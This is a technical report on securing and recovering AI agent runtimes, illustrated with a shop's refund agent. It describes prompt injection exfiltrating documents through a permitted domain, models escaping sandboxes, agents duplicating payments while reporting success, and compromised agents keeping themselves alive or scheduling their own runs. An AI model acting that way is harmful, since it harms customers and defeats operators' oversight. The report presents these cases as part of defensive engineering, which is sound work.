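Egress control limits which outside addresses or services an environment can reach. It could have stopped the screenshot from leaving Microsoft's system, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends starting with no connections and adding only those the agent needs. Its example policy lets an agent reach DNS, its tool gateway and one model provider. Sandboxes for running code usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request needs approval and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

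The list should contain domain names rather than IP addresses, because large services often change their IP addresses and an outdated list can block legitimate traffic. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* describes this problem with GitHub and several sources of software packages. Microsoft offers settings that send such traffic around the customer's firewall while the customer updates it, but warns against relying on them permanently.

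Mehta and Agarwal describe a microVM that blocks outgoing traffic unless a rule permits it, but the product documentation and Microsoft's set-up guide both list unrestricted internet access as the default. Customers can instead limit traffic to a list of permitted addresses or route it through their own network, and Microsoft recommends the second option for production. Even then, the preview version sends traffic from connectors, which link the agent to other services, over the public internet. Anyone who deploys the agent should therefore test what it can reach.

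An agent restricted to a short list of permitted domains can still do a great deal through them. Claude Cowork, for example, uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's account on a permitted domain. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it.

Anthropic's fix requires the session's own credential and blocks instructions that would make the service fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

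The shop can apply the same lesson to its payment service, whose domain may offer refunds, new payout accounts and exports of customer data. If the sandbox could reach that domain with a valid key, the agent could misuse all of these functions. The shop's sandbox reaches only the proxy, which accepts refund requests and has no code for the other functions. The lookup program needs only the order database.

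*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes more specific permissions. Before an agent could send anything, a trusted authority would have to grant it a permission naming the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The refund agent might get permission to send a customer their order's delivery date to answer their question. A proxy can check the destination reliably. It can check the type of data if the message follows a fixed template, but not if the agent writes freely. Purpose is the hardest to check, because the same email could answer a question or help commit fraud.

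### Where isolation stops helping

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that capable models have broken out of isolated environments. The shop should therefore choose limits that still hold if an agent escapes its sandbox. An escaped refund agent would still have no payment key, and the proxy would still reject a sixth €200 refund. The agent could do more damage if the proxy ran on the same machine as the agent or if other systems on the network accepted requests without a credential.

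An agent can also cause harm without leaving its sandbox, by using its authority badly. When Azure SRE Agent shut down the virtual machine, it used valid access through a permitted route. No sandbox or vault could have detected the mistake. In August, Microsoft's rule was to let the agent read freely, require a person's approval for changes and block deletions. This is safe, but it requires the same approval for restarting a test machine as for shutting down a critical one.

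Microsoft is building a separate guard to distinguish them. It checks the operation, its target and whether the evidence for it is current and complete. A change to a test machine might go ahead automatically, but if a safety check were missing, a person would decide. The engineers describe this as the least settled part of their design. They don't publish figures for how often the guard is right, so it's too early to rely on it in place of approval.

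They have also found gaps between the controls. In one case, a policy blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could achieve the same effect through another tool that the policy did not cover. In another, an outside tool could gain new functions after an operator approved it, and the system had no way to detect the change. The shop should therefore enforce its refund limit at a point every payment must pass through, not in the tool the agent normally uses to request a refund.

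When an agent serves many people, someone with few permissions may get it to use permissions that belong to someone else, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a customer might ask the refund agent for a neighbour's order, and the agent's own credential might allow the lookup. Microsoft now sets the tools, data and credentials in each session according to the person making the request, and restricts which shared memory that person can change. The agent can't increase that person's authority, though the environment can reduce it.

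For the refund agent, the service that receives a message identifies the customer and passes that identity to the lookup program separately from the conversation. The program searches only that customer's orders, so it finds nothing if the customer types in another customer's order number or a hidden instruction supplies one.

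## Stopping a task halfway and resuming it

An agent that stays within its permissions can still pay the same refund twice. Suppose the payment service refunds the €60 for the kettle, and the runtime crashes before recording the refund. A new harness reads the session log, finds a refund request with no result, and sends the request again. The proxy allows the second refund because it is within both limits, so the customer receives €120.

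### Where a crash can fall

The model's reply goes into the session log first. The proxy then checks the request, logs that it intends to pay the refund and contacts the payment service, which pays and replies. Finally, the proxy logs the result. The right way to restart depends on how far the refund had got before the task stopped.

| The runtime stops | Payment | What the log shows | What to do on restart |
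|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging the model's reply | Not made | The customer's message | Call the model |
| After logging the reply, before logging the intention | Not made | A refund request | Send the request to the proxy |
| After logging the intention, before contacting the service | Not made | An intention with no result | Find out what happened |
| While the request is on its way | May still go through | An intention with no result | Find out what happened |
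| After the payment, before logging the result | Made | An intention with no result | Find out what happened |
| After logging the result | Made | A result | Continue with the receipt |

In three of these cases the log looks the same, so the restarted runtime cannot determine from it whether the customer has the money. The intention entry at least shows that the outcome needs checking. Without it, all three would look like a request that never reached the proxy, and the restarted harness would send it again.

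*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions drawn mainly from building a desktop harness. One rule is to log any call with side effects before the tool starts. After a crash, the harness either tells the model "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or refuses to continue until a person has resolved the uncertainty. Joshi's harness hands each log entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so the entry survives a killed process but might not survive a power cut. For refunds, the proxy should wait until the entry is on disk before sending the call.

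### Making a repeated request harmless

The proxy could check with the payment service whether the refund exists and send it again only if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of recovery in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When a service had acted but its reply got lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of cases.

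Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. If the service lists no refund, the proxy has no way to determine whether the request was lost or is only late. A proxy that eventually resends the request will issue the refund twice if the delay is long enough, but one that never resends it will leave the customer unpaid if the request was lost. Waiting before checking works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

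An idempotency key avoids the problem. Before sending a request, the proxy logs it with a unique key, which it also includes in the request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. After a crash, the proxy sends the same request with the same key. If the first request was lost, the second one pays the customer. If the first succeeded, the service returns the original result without paying again. If the first is delayed, only the request that arrives earlier takes effect. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe's rules, also rejects a repeated key with different details, so a restarted agent could not reuse the key to refund €70.

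In Li's simulation, offering keys on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates involved agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. Repeating a refund was not risky in this simulation because the billing service ignored the second request. A real service that allows partial refunds may not ignore it, since two €60 refunds on a €150 order could both be valid.

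A key protects the shop only while the payment service keeps a record of it. If a task resumes after that record is gone, the proxy should look up the refund and call in a person if the result is unclear.

### Who should create the key

The model is a poor choice for writing the reference numbers that a bank uses to detect duplicate payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that transferred money through a simulated bank and was then restored to a state saved before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent wrote a new reference number and the bank paid again. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. A dishonest payee could cause such a restore by running a service that the agent contacts after paying, such as one that confirms receipts, and having it return a reply that crashes the agent.

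Li's agents did much better with keys, probably because they retried within the same conversation and could still read the key they had used. The restored agent had no record of its key.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) enforced keys that the model supplied when it rewrote failed code. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key. The test covered only 17 cases and one small model, but its result is consistent with that of the bank experiment.

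Software could instead compute the key from the request's contents, such as the customer, order and amount. Trofimov and Novikov checked this idea against 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. Matching keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them, but would also have matched actions the task required in 30 of the recorded episodes. For example, if both kettles in an order are cracked, the customer is owed two refunds of €60, and a key based on contents would block the second.

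*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes deriving keys from the task's identifier. The shop can build each key from the session's identifier and the tool call's position in the log. The two kettle refunds then get different keys, and a retry of either refund reuses that refund's key. A compromised harness could generate new keys by making up positions, so the proxy's limits are still necessary.

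### Replaying decisions from the log

This key stays the same only if the restarted harness reuses the model's logged reply. If the harness called the model again, the model might look up the order first, offer a replacement or request €55, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that replies from hosted models can vary even with that randomness set to zero, because the number of requests the provider processes together can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding errors.

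Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimate the rate at about 25%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted data or took a new, incorrect action, such as ordering the wrong product, and idempotency keys offer little protection against these errors. Most of the cases come from a simulated shopping application and a few model set-ups, so the rate may not apply to other agents.

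A harness that replays the log starts the task from the beginning, but whenever it reaches a model call or tool call with a recorded result, it uses that result, so the completed part of the task can't turn out differently. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that replays results this way without contacting the model's provider or running the tool. In the kettle conversation, the harness would recover the order record and the model's refund request from the log. Its first live action would be to settle the refund with the original key.

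The harness must also match each recorded reply to the right request. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores a hash of every request and returns a recorded reply only when the hashes match. If the shop had edited the agent's instructions since the crash, the hashes would differ. The harness should then stop, because a fresh model call could take the task in a new direction after money has moved.

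### Undoing completed steps

Sometimes a task cannot continue, and leaving it half finished would be wrong. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, addressed this problem for database transactions that last hours or days. A saga splits such a transaction into smaller ones, T1 to Tn, and pairs each with a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, that undoes its effect. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

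T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

Either every step completes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. It logs each command before acting on it, so it can resume the compensation after a crash.

Compensation reverses the effect of one step and keeps later changes, rather than restoring the earlier state. Suppose the kettle refund raises the shop's daily total from €700 to €760, and other refunds then raise it to €900. If the bank cancels the kettle refund, the proxy should subtract €60 and record €840. Writing back the old total of €700 would erase €140 of other customers' refunds.

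Some actions have no true inverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile, and suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem. Recent papers disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats it as irreversible and requires explicit authorization for such actions. The stricter view suits the shop, because a correction cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

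The order of steps can reduce the need for compensation. The agent should email the receipt only after the payment service confirms the refund. If the email then fails, the runtime should retry it and leave the refund alone. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. It needs no compensating transactions, but it assumes that every remaining step will eventually succeed.

Compensations can fail too, and for these cases Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend either a second version of the code or a person who can fix the fault. Leaving compensation to a model adds another risk. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a model to find the inputs for its compensating calls, because the model may invent them. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the task began.

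The shop can write its compensations in advance because its agent has only three tools. *LogAct* (2026) points out that an agent free to choose arbitrary actions has no predefined way to undo them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that only 27 of 435 works offer any form of rollback, and even fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment.

### Treating every stop as a crash

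Most software has a clean shutdown procedure and separate code for recovering from crashes. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argued for dropping the shutdown procedure, so that a program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. Since crashes are unavoidable, the recovery code has to exist anyway, and running it at every start exposes its bugs early. Restarting this way can also be faster. In an informal comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 seconds to restart after a crash.

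Such a program must keep all important state in dedicated stores, and most of its requests must be safe to repeat. The shop's agent comes close to this design because every invocation begins by reading the session log. The same code therefore handles a customer's second message and recovery from a crash in the middle of a refund.

The off switch must work without relying on the program's own code. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the desktop harness, the harness immediately reported an abort, but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect in all three trials. Destroying the whole environment would have stopped the command, but it could not have recalled a request already sent to another service. A stop during a refund therefore leaves the same uncertainty as a crash.

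Joshi tests recovery by killing the program at fixed points, such as before, during and after a tool call. The shop can do the same for each row of the table above, using a dummy payment service, and check that the customer receives exactly €60.

### Durable execution and waiting for approval

Several platforms, including Temporal and Restate, now provide logging and replay as a service, called durable execution. AWS's *Lambda durable functions* describes a version for ordinary serverless code. The developer wraps each call to an outside service in a "step", and Lambda saves a checkpoint with the result when the step finishes. After an interruption, the function runs again from the beginning but skips completed steps and uses their stored results. One execution can last up to a year.

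For the refund agent, each model call and each tool call would be a step. The agent would still need idempotency keys, because if the function crashes after the payment but before the checkpoint, Lambda has no stored result and may run the step again. Code outside a step also runs again at every replay, so a random key generated there would change.

Durable execution also lets an agent wait for a person without keeping a process running. Suppose the shop adds a rule that a colleague must approve any refund above €150, and a customer asks for €180 on a Friday evening. Lambda ends an ordinary function after 15 minutes (van Dongen and Shilman, 2025, *Building Resilient AI Agents on Serverless*), but the colleague may not reply until morning.

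A durable function creates an identifier for the decision and sends it to the colleague with the order number, amount and recipient. According to AWS's *Basic concepts*, Lambda then saves the checkpoint log and stops the execution. AWS doesn't charge for compute during the wait. When the colleague decides, the approval page sends the answer and the identifier to AWS. Lambda starts the function again, replays the completed steps and returns the decision as the result of the wait.

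A wait needs a deadline and a safe default. An AWS sample application, Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, fails closed by rejecting the request if nobody answers within 24 hours. It emails the approver links to approve or reject the request. The shop should require a login before a link takes effect, in case someone else obtains the email.

If the code changes during a long wait, the old log may no longer match it. Van Dongen and Shilman describe how their system, Restate, sends each waiting task back to the version of the code on which it started. This keeps old bugs in use until those tasks finish, which is another reason to enforce limits in the proxy. The proxy applies its current rules to every version.

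### Aborting, pausing or handing over

When a check fails partway through a task, the runtime can abort the task, pause it or hand it to a person.

Aborting is safe if nothing has taken effect yet, if the completed steps can stand on their own, or if the shop has tested a way to compensate for them. If the policy engine fails before the kettle refund, the runtime can end the task and tell the customer that the shop has not yet paid. Aborting is unsafe while a payment's outcome is unknown, because the customer may ask again in a new session, where the refund would get a new key and could be paid twice.

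Pausing a task is appropriate when the fault is temporary, such as an unreachable budget store, and the unfinished work can wait without causing harm. A refund can wait, for example, but a fire warning cannot. To pause a task, the runtime should save it, set a deadline and end the process.

A person should take over when the payment service cannot establish what happened, when a compensation fails or when a pause reaches its deadline. In Li's simulation, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases where they had no way to check an action's outcome, and duplicates were less common than for actions the agents could check themselves. But the simulated operator always knew the outcome and answered within 15 minutes. A real operator needs the log, the key and access to the payment service's records. The agent's account isn't enough, because agents reported success in 90% of episodes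 where they had duplicated an action.

Handing a task to a colleague is safe only if the colleague is available and the agent stops working on it. If the agent continues, both might make the same payment.

### Authorizing a resumed task again

The log records what the agent asked for and what the proxy allowed at the time, but it does not authorize the action now. During Friday's wait, the agent's credential may have expired, an operator may have pressed the stop switch, or another agent may have refunded the same order. The proxy must therefore repeat every check just before it pays. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a service rejects out-of-date proposals at the moment of action and sends approved ones through an outbox, a stored queue whose messages are safe to send more than once.

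Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to just after it received a single-use approval. The agent could use the approval again for a different action if the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. The shop should keep such a list outside the agent and tie each approval to one order, amount, recipient and idempotency key. The agent can then retry the same refund but cannot use the approval to refund someone else.

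The proxy also has to recognise a retry when it checks the daily total. Suppose the total was €940 and the proxy counted a €60 refund before a crash, bringing it to €1,000. If it counted the retry as a new refund, it would block a payment it had already counted from finishing.

If the new checks fail while the outcome is still unknown, the proxy should not send the refund again, even with the same key, because that could make a payment the shop no longer permits. It should also keep counting the €60 toward the daily total, because the first request may still go through. It can safely check the refund's status with the payment service, and if the service has no record of it, a colleague should decide what to do.

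## Scaling to zero

The durable function handling a €180 refund runs no process while it waits overnight for a colleague's approval. The shop can likewise run the whole agent only while a customer's message needs an answer. The platform must then determine when to start the agent, when its work has ended and what to delete afterwards.

### From trigger to removal

Agyn is an open-source platform on which organisations can run their own agents. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), whose company makes the platform, describe in *Agyn* how it starts an agent when a message arrives on a conversation thread. A notification service publishes the message as an event, and a program called the orchestrator determines which agent the thread needs. The orchestrator fetches that agent's secrets, requests a network identity for it and starts a pod, a group of containers that run together. The pod attaches the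 files from earlier sessions and receives the thread's history, so the agent can continue where it left off.

While active, the agent sends a keep-alive signal every ten seconds. After five idle minutes, or a different timeout set by the operator, the orchestrator stops the pod and deletes its network identity. The files and the thread's history remain, and the next message starts a new pod with both.

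The agent's own software sends the keep-alive signal, so a compromised agent could keep signalling and never appear idle. AgentCore, Amazon's hosted agent runtime, has a similar weakness. According to AWS, the platform tracks incoming requests itself but relies on the agent's code to report background work by answering health checks with "HealthyBusy". AgentCore's maximum lifetime, eight hours by default, ends the microVM even if the agent still reports that it is busy. Benkovich and Valkov mention no such limit for Agyn. AWS lets operators set both the idle timeout and the maximum lifetime as low as 60 seconds. The refund agent rarely needs more than a minute to answer a message, so the shop could set the maximum lifetime to five minutes.

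Removal can also fail. If Agyn's orchestrator crashed, nothing in the cycle above would stop the idle pods. The shop's credential issuer can guard against this by renewing an agent's credential only while the agent's session has an unanswered message. An agent left running after its work is done would then lose access to the proxy within minutes. Removal is also too slow for emergencies, since AgentCore can take up to 15 seconds to end a session. An operator who wants to stop a refund should use the stop switch at the proxy.

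### What an attacker finds when nothing is running

Between messages, the agent has no process to break into and no live identity to steal. If an attacker copied the identity earlier, the copy stops working when the orchestrator deletes the original. The shop can also fail closed at the trigger, because its message service starts an agent only for a customer it has identified. If identification fails, no agent starts.

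Suppose the shop has 15 conversations a day, and each keeps the agent busy for 33 seconds. A permanently running agent is exposed for 24 hours a day. A five-minute idle timeout reduces the exposure to about 83 minutes, and removing the agent as soon as it has replied reduces it to about 8 minutes.

Scaling to zero, like replacing servers on a schedule, helps against an attacker who has to find a running agent, but not against one who can start the agent by writing to the shop.

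A schedule can also trigger the agent, without any customer contacting the shop. If the shop added a nightly job to follow up unanswered complaints, the agent would read text written by strangers with no colleague watching. The nightly job should therefore have narrower permissions than the daytime agent, perhaps order lookups but no refunds. The agent should also be unable to create or change its own triggers. Otherwise, a single successful prompt injection could schedule further runs after the original environment had been deleted.

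Stored state also remains. Agyn attaches the same files to each new pod, so a malicious file from one session is still there in the next. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe more generally in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent's memory, settings and schedules outlast a session and shape later ones. A stolen key for an outside service also keeps working after the pod is gone, until someone revokes it.

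### Removal and suspension

When AgentCore removes an idle session's microVM, it clears the memory and keeps only the files that the operator stored separately. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosted agents, removes the computing resources after 15 idle minutes but keeps the session's home folder and uploaded files for up to 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions*. On both platforms, shutting down an idle session permanently removes any malicious program that exists only in memory.

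A suspended Lambda MicroVM, by contrast, would resume with that program still running. AWS charges nothing for computing while the MicroVM is suspended, so a suspended agent looks much like a removed one on the bill.

The restored memory may also be out of date. An agent suspended on Monday evening might resume on Tuesday with Monday's refund total in memory. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, warn that even a perfectly restored agent may rely on facts that have since changed. The shop's proxy limits this danger because it rereads the total and the stop switch for every refund.

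Snapshots can multiply the problem. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, lets developers save a sandbox's files, memory and running processes. As Wu and colleagues describe, these snapshots last until someone deletes them, and developers can start many sandboxes from one snapshot. If a developer took a snapshot after an attack, every sandbox started from it would contain the attacker's program.

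Lambda has two settings that make suspension less risky. An operator can limit how long a MicroVM may stay suspended, after which Lambda terminates it and it can't be resumed. The operator can also turn off automatic resumption, so the MicroVM resumes only on an explicit command. The shop could then have a small program check the stop switch before giving that command.

The refund agent's state is in the session log, so the shop has little reason to take even this reduced risk and should remove the agent instead.

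### How much of a session is waiting

An agent can be idle in the middle of a task as well as between messages. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured how long agents wait for the model and what they reserve while they wait. Sreenivasa works for Amazon Web Services, which provides two of the platforms studied, AgentCore and Lambda, but did the study independently of that job, using personal accounts and funds and no non-public information from Amazon.

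The agents handled customer service for simulated retail customers, which is close to the refund agent's job. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with either the LangGraph or Strands agent framework. Some ran on AgentCore and others in a container that Sreenivasa hosted. The data cover 3,549 steps in 384 sessions.

The median wait for a model's reply was 2.74 seconds with LangGraph and 2.59 seconds with Strands. Each extra token (a word or part of a word) in the reply added about 19 milliseconds. Longer conversations did not add to the wait in these sessions, which reached about 10,000 tokens.

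The agent's own computing took far less time, an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds per step. This figure is less certain than the wait because Sreenivasa's timer around each model call counted the framework's work in preparing the request and reading the reply as waiting. The low estimate omits that work, while the high estimate adds it back, based on separate tests in which the framework did all its usual work but received scripted replies instead of contacting a model. The high estimate also accounts for the extra processor time a step used after a realistic wait, which on Sreenivasa's desktop computer was roughly two to five times as much in total as immediately after another step.

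On these figures, computing takes up only 0.2% to 1.5% of a step. If each session has its own environment, the number of environments reserved for every processor core in use is:

(wait + computing) / computing

For LangGraph at the low estimate, this is (2,740 + 4.5) / 4.5, or about 610. Across both frameworks and both estimates, the range is about 70 to 600. A thousand sessions would therefore reserve a thousand environments but keep only 2 to 15 cores busy. Sreenivasa checked this by running up to 400 sessions at once on the desktop, again with scripted replies but with waits taken from the real sessions. Scaled up to a thousand sessions, the load was 3.8 to 9.3 cores, within the calculated range.

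### Little's law and sessions left open

Little's law gives the average number of sessions in progress, provided that traffic is steady:

sessions in progress = arrivals per second × seconds each session lasts

Sreenivasa applied it to a simulation of much heavier traffic, drawing the number of steps and the length of the waits from the real sessions. About 30 sessions arrived every second and lasted 33 seconds on average, which gives about 1,000 sessions at a time (30 × 33). With one environment per session, the simulation reserved 1,008 environments on average.

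That assumes the calling software closes each session when the conversation ends. Otherwise, AgentCore keeps the environment for another 15 minutes, so a 33-second session occupies it for 933 seconds. The simulated total for the same conversations rose to 28,432 environments, 28 times as many.

The multiple of 28 depends on how short the sessions are. The simulated customers never paused to read or type. If pauses added ten minutes to each conversation, a session would last 633 seconds when closed and 1,533 when left open, so leaving it open would multiply the number of environments by only about 2.4.

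Unclosed sessions can also shut customers out. AgentCore's largest default quota is 5,000 active sessions, and idle sessions count towards it. If each conversation lasts 33 seconds, the quota allows about 150 new conversations a second when the software closes each session afterwards, but only about five when it doesn't. An attacker who opened six conversations a second and abandoned them could fill the quota within about 15 minutes.

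AWS provides a command that closes a session immediately. The shop's message service should send it once the reply has gone to the customer and rely on the idle timeout only if the command fails. The agent shouldn't have permission to use the command, because an attacker who controlled the agent might close other customers' sessions.

Sreenivasa also simulated sessions that share environments. When up to 64 sessions shared an environment with two processor cores, the average number of environments fell from 1,008 to 17. For 99% of steps, sharing added at most 40 milliseconds of delay, even at the highest estimate of computing time. With 256 sessions per environment, about five environments were enough, but steps queued for seconds at that highest estimate.

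These simulations count the environments that a platform customer reserves. They do not show what the environments cost the provider, which can put many idle microVMs on one physical machine.

### What nine platforms charge for and share

Sreenivasa also compared nine platforms, using their public documentation as of 27 October 2026.

| Platform | What the customer pays for while the agent waits for the model | What one environment serves |
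|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Memory, but not processor time | One session |
| Microsoft Foundry hosted agents | Processor and memory | One session |
| Google Vertex AI Agent Engine | Processor and memory | Nine requests by default, or one if the agent's code is synchronous |
| AWS Lambda functions | Memory for the whole wait | One request |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Computing while running, storage while suspended | One session |
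| AWS Lambda web functions | Active processor time | Many requests |
| AWS Lambda Managed Instances | Machines by the hour | Many requests |
| Google Cloud Run | The whole time any request is in progress | 80 requests by default, up to 1,000 |
| Cloudflare Workers | Processor time | Many requests |

Synchronous code, in the Vertex row, stops and waits for each reply, so it cannot handle another request in the meantime.

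A platform can charge little for waiting while still holding the environment. AgentCore stops charging for processor time during a model call, but the microVM stays reserved. Lambda charges only for storage while a MicroVM is suspended, but the MicroVM still counts towards the account's memory quota. Lambda also suspends a MicroVM only after a period without traffic, so it can't free the environment during a 2.7-second wait in the middle of a request. Lambda's durable functions stop counting towards the quota while they wait for a timer or a colleague's decision. By Sreenivasa's reading of the documentation, they still count during a model call inside a step.

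The money involved may be small. Sreenivasa calculates that computing costs a few per cent of what the model's tokens cost, but Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *TRENV-X* that it made up as much as 42% of the total bill for some agents. The share was higher for complex agents, such as those that ran web browsers, because they need more memory and do more work besides calling the model. The refund agent is much more like Sreenivasa's agents, so its computing cost is a weak reason for or against scaling to zero, and quotas and exposure to attack matter more.

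### How long a cold start takes

An agent that has scaled to zero must start again before it can answer. Published start-up times vary by a factor of thousands, largely because researchers measure different things.

| What the researchers timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a container whose image is not on the machine | 17.4 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Restoring a microVM by copying all its memory | 0.77 to 1.7 seconds | Huang and colleagues |
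| Restoring a microVM in CubeSandbox | 0.64 seconds | *DeltaBox* |
| Restoring a microVM in E2B | 0.42 seconds | *DeltaBox* |
| Restoring a gVisor container with one library loaded | 0.29 to 0.42 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Rolling back an agent's process and files in DeltaBox | 0.002 seconds | *DeltaBox* |

DeltaBox is fast because it keeps a frozen copy of the process in memory and makes new processes from it. This is useful for an agent that tries many approaches and often has to backtrack, but the copy has to stay in memory throughout, so the DeltaBox time is not for a start from zero.

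E2B's delay was 0.42 seconds, and 61% of it was spent waiting for the agent's first response after the virtual machine had resumed. A platform that reports only resume time can therefore understate how long a customer waits.

Environments take longer to start when many start at once. Huang and colleagues found that setting up the network alone took 400 milliseconds when 15 containers started together. Their system, TrEnv-X, avoids much of this work by cleaning used sandboxes and reusing them for other functions. In a test with 200 agents, it started them 35% to 49% faster than E2B.

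The methods behind that speed also weaken security. TrEnv-X ends the old processes and deletes their file changes, but it keeps network settings such as firewall rules, which an earlier function might have altered. Huang and colleagues recommend a new network for functions that change these settings or need very strong security. Sandboxes that start from the same saved memory also share its layout, which defeats the common defence of placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses. Other snapshot systems have the same problem.

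A typical cold start is tolerable for the refund agent. The four model calls in the kettle conversation would take about 11 seconds at Sreenivasa's median, so a 0.4-second start would add less than 4%. The slowest starts matter more, because a fail-closed runtime refuses work that misses its deadline. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, 95% of environments were ready within 1.57 seconds for familiar kinds of script and within 7.07 seconds for unfamiliar ones. The shop should therefore base its deadlines on the slowest starts it is willing to accept. It should also keep the proxy running all the time, so that a refund never waits for the check itself to start.

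A platform can hide some of the delay by starting sandboxes early. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes predicting which sandbox the agent will need and launching it while the model is still writing its reply. A wrong guess wastes a sandbox and leaves it running for an action that nobody has requested, so the sandbox should receive no credentials or customer data until the request arrives.

### Isolating sessions without paying for idle time

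Sharing an environment saves the most capacity, but it weakens the separation between customers. Microsoft (2026) argues that sharing a container between sessions is unsafe, because agents write files, run code and hold sensitive information. Sreenivasa agrees that isolation is valuable and set out only to measure its overhead. Of the nine platforms, those that isolate each session also reserve an environment for it while it waits.

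A small business should give every session its own environment, because this ties up very little capacity. Even if the shop left all 15 of its daily conversations open, it would reserve an average of only 0.16 environments over the day. The choice is harder for a company with a thousand conversations in progress, which could need either a thousand environments or 17, depending on whether each session has its own.

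Such a company could share the harness and isolate only the tools. The harness is the part that waits, and in the refund agent it runs only code that the shop wrote. A separate sandbox would still start for each customer's lookups. However, 64 conversations would then share one process, so a bug could put one customer's address in another's reply. If the harness ran part of a model's reply as code, as Codewhale did, an attacker could read all 64 conversations.

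The session log would also allow the harness to shut down after sending each request to the model and a new one to start when the reply arrived. A small shared service would hold the connection in between. If starting took 0.4 seconds and computing took 40 milliseconds, each step would occupy an isolated environment for 0.44 seconds instead of about 2.8. The company would need roughly a sixth as many environments, but customers would wait 0.4 seconds longer at every step. The shared service would also handle every customer's messages, although it would run no tools.

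Longer pauses are easier to use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes production coding sessions that sat idle for anywhere from seconds to a whole night while their sandboxes stayed reserved. It recommends a separate "waiting" state, in which the harness sends the platform the event or deadline that will resume the session. The platform could then move the sandbox's contents to cheaper storage and restore them before the session resumes. If those contents include memory, this is suspension and carries the same risk of preserving an attacker's program.

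*TenonAgent* (2026) deletes the sandbox between actions and rebuilds it from a clean image and saved files, so the sandbox's memory doesn't need to be saved. This works only if the conversation and the task's progress are stored outside the sandbox, each action runs as a new process, and any files that later actions need are in designated folders. All processes from the last action must also have ended, and their results must have been recorded. The refund agent's lookups meet these conditions.

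If a task doesn't meet the conditions for deleting its sandbox, perhaps because it needs a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. This protects the task from losing its work, but an attacker might leave a program running to prevent the sandbox from ever being deleted. The sandbox therefore needs a maximum lifetime that nothing inside it can extend.

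## Limiting and coordinating simultaneous agents

A maximum lifetime limits how long one sandbox can last, but a platform that starts agents on demand may have hundreds running at once. The runtime therefore needs enforced limits on how many agents run and on what they do together. This report calls this governed concurrency, which is not an established term. Engineers usually distinguish admission control, which decides whether new work may start, from concurrency control, which stops simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other's data. An agent runtime needs both, because even when there is good reason to run two copies of the refund agent, they can still overspend together.

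### How automatic scaling multiplies a fault

AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* explains that Lambda creates a separate environment for each simultaneous request. It keeps adding environments until the account reaches its limit, which is 1,000 by default across all functions in a region. Lambda adds them whether or not the work is useful, so it can also run many copies of a faulty agent at once.

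Suppose the shop lets its agent start helpers, and a bug makes every agent start two more. If the original agent is generation zero, generation n contains 2ⁿ agents, so the tenth contains 1,024. At 30 seconds per generation, the tenth generation starts after five minutes. If none of the earlier agents has finished by then, 2,047 agents are running.

Lambda's default limit would stop this growth in the ninth generation, but by then the runaway agents would have used all the account's capacity, so the shop's other functions, including one that sends fire warnings, could not start. AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function* describes a setting that prevents this. If the shop reserves five units of concurrency for the refund agent, at most five copies can run at once. If it reserves ten for the fire-warning function, no other function can use those ten.

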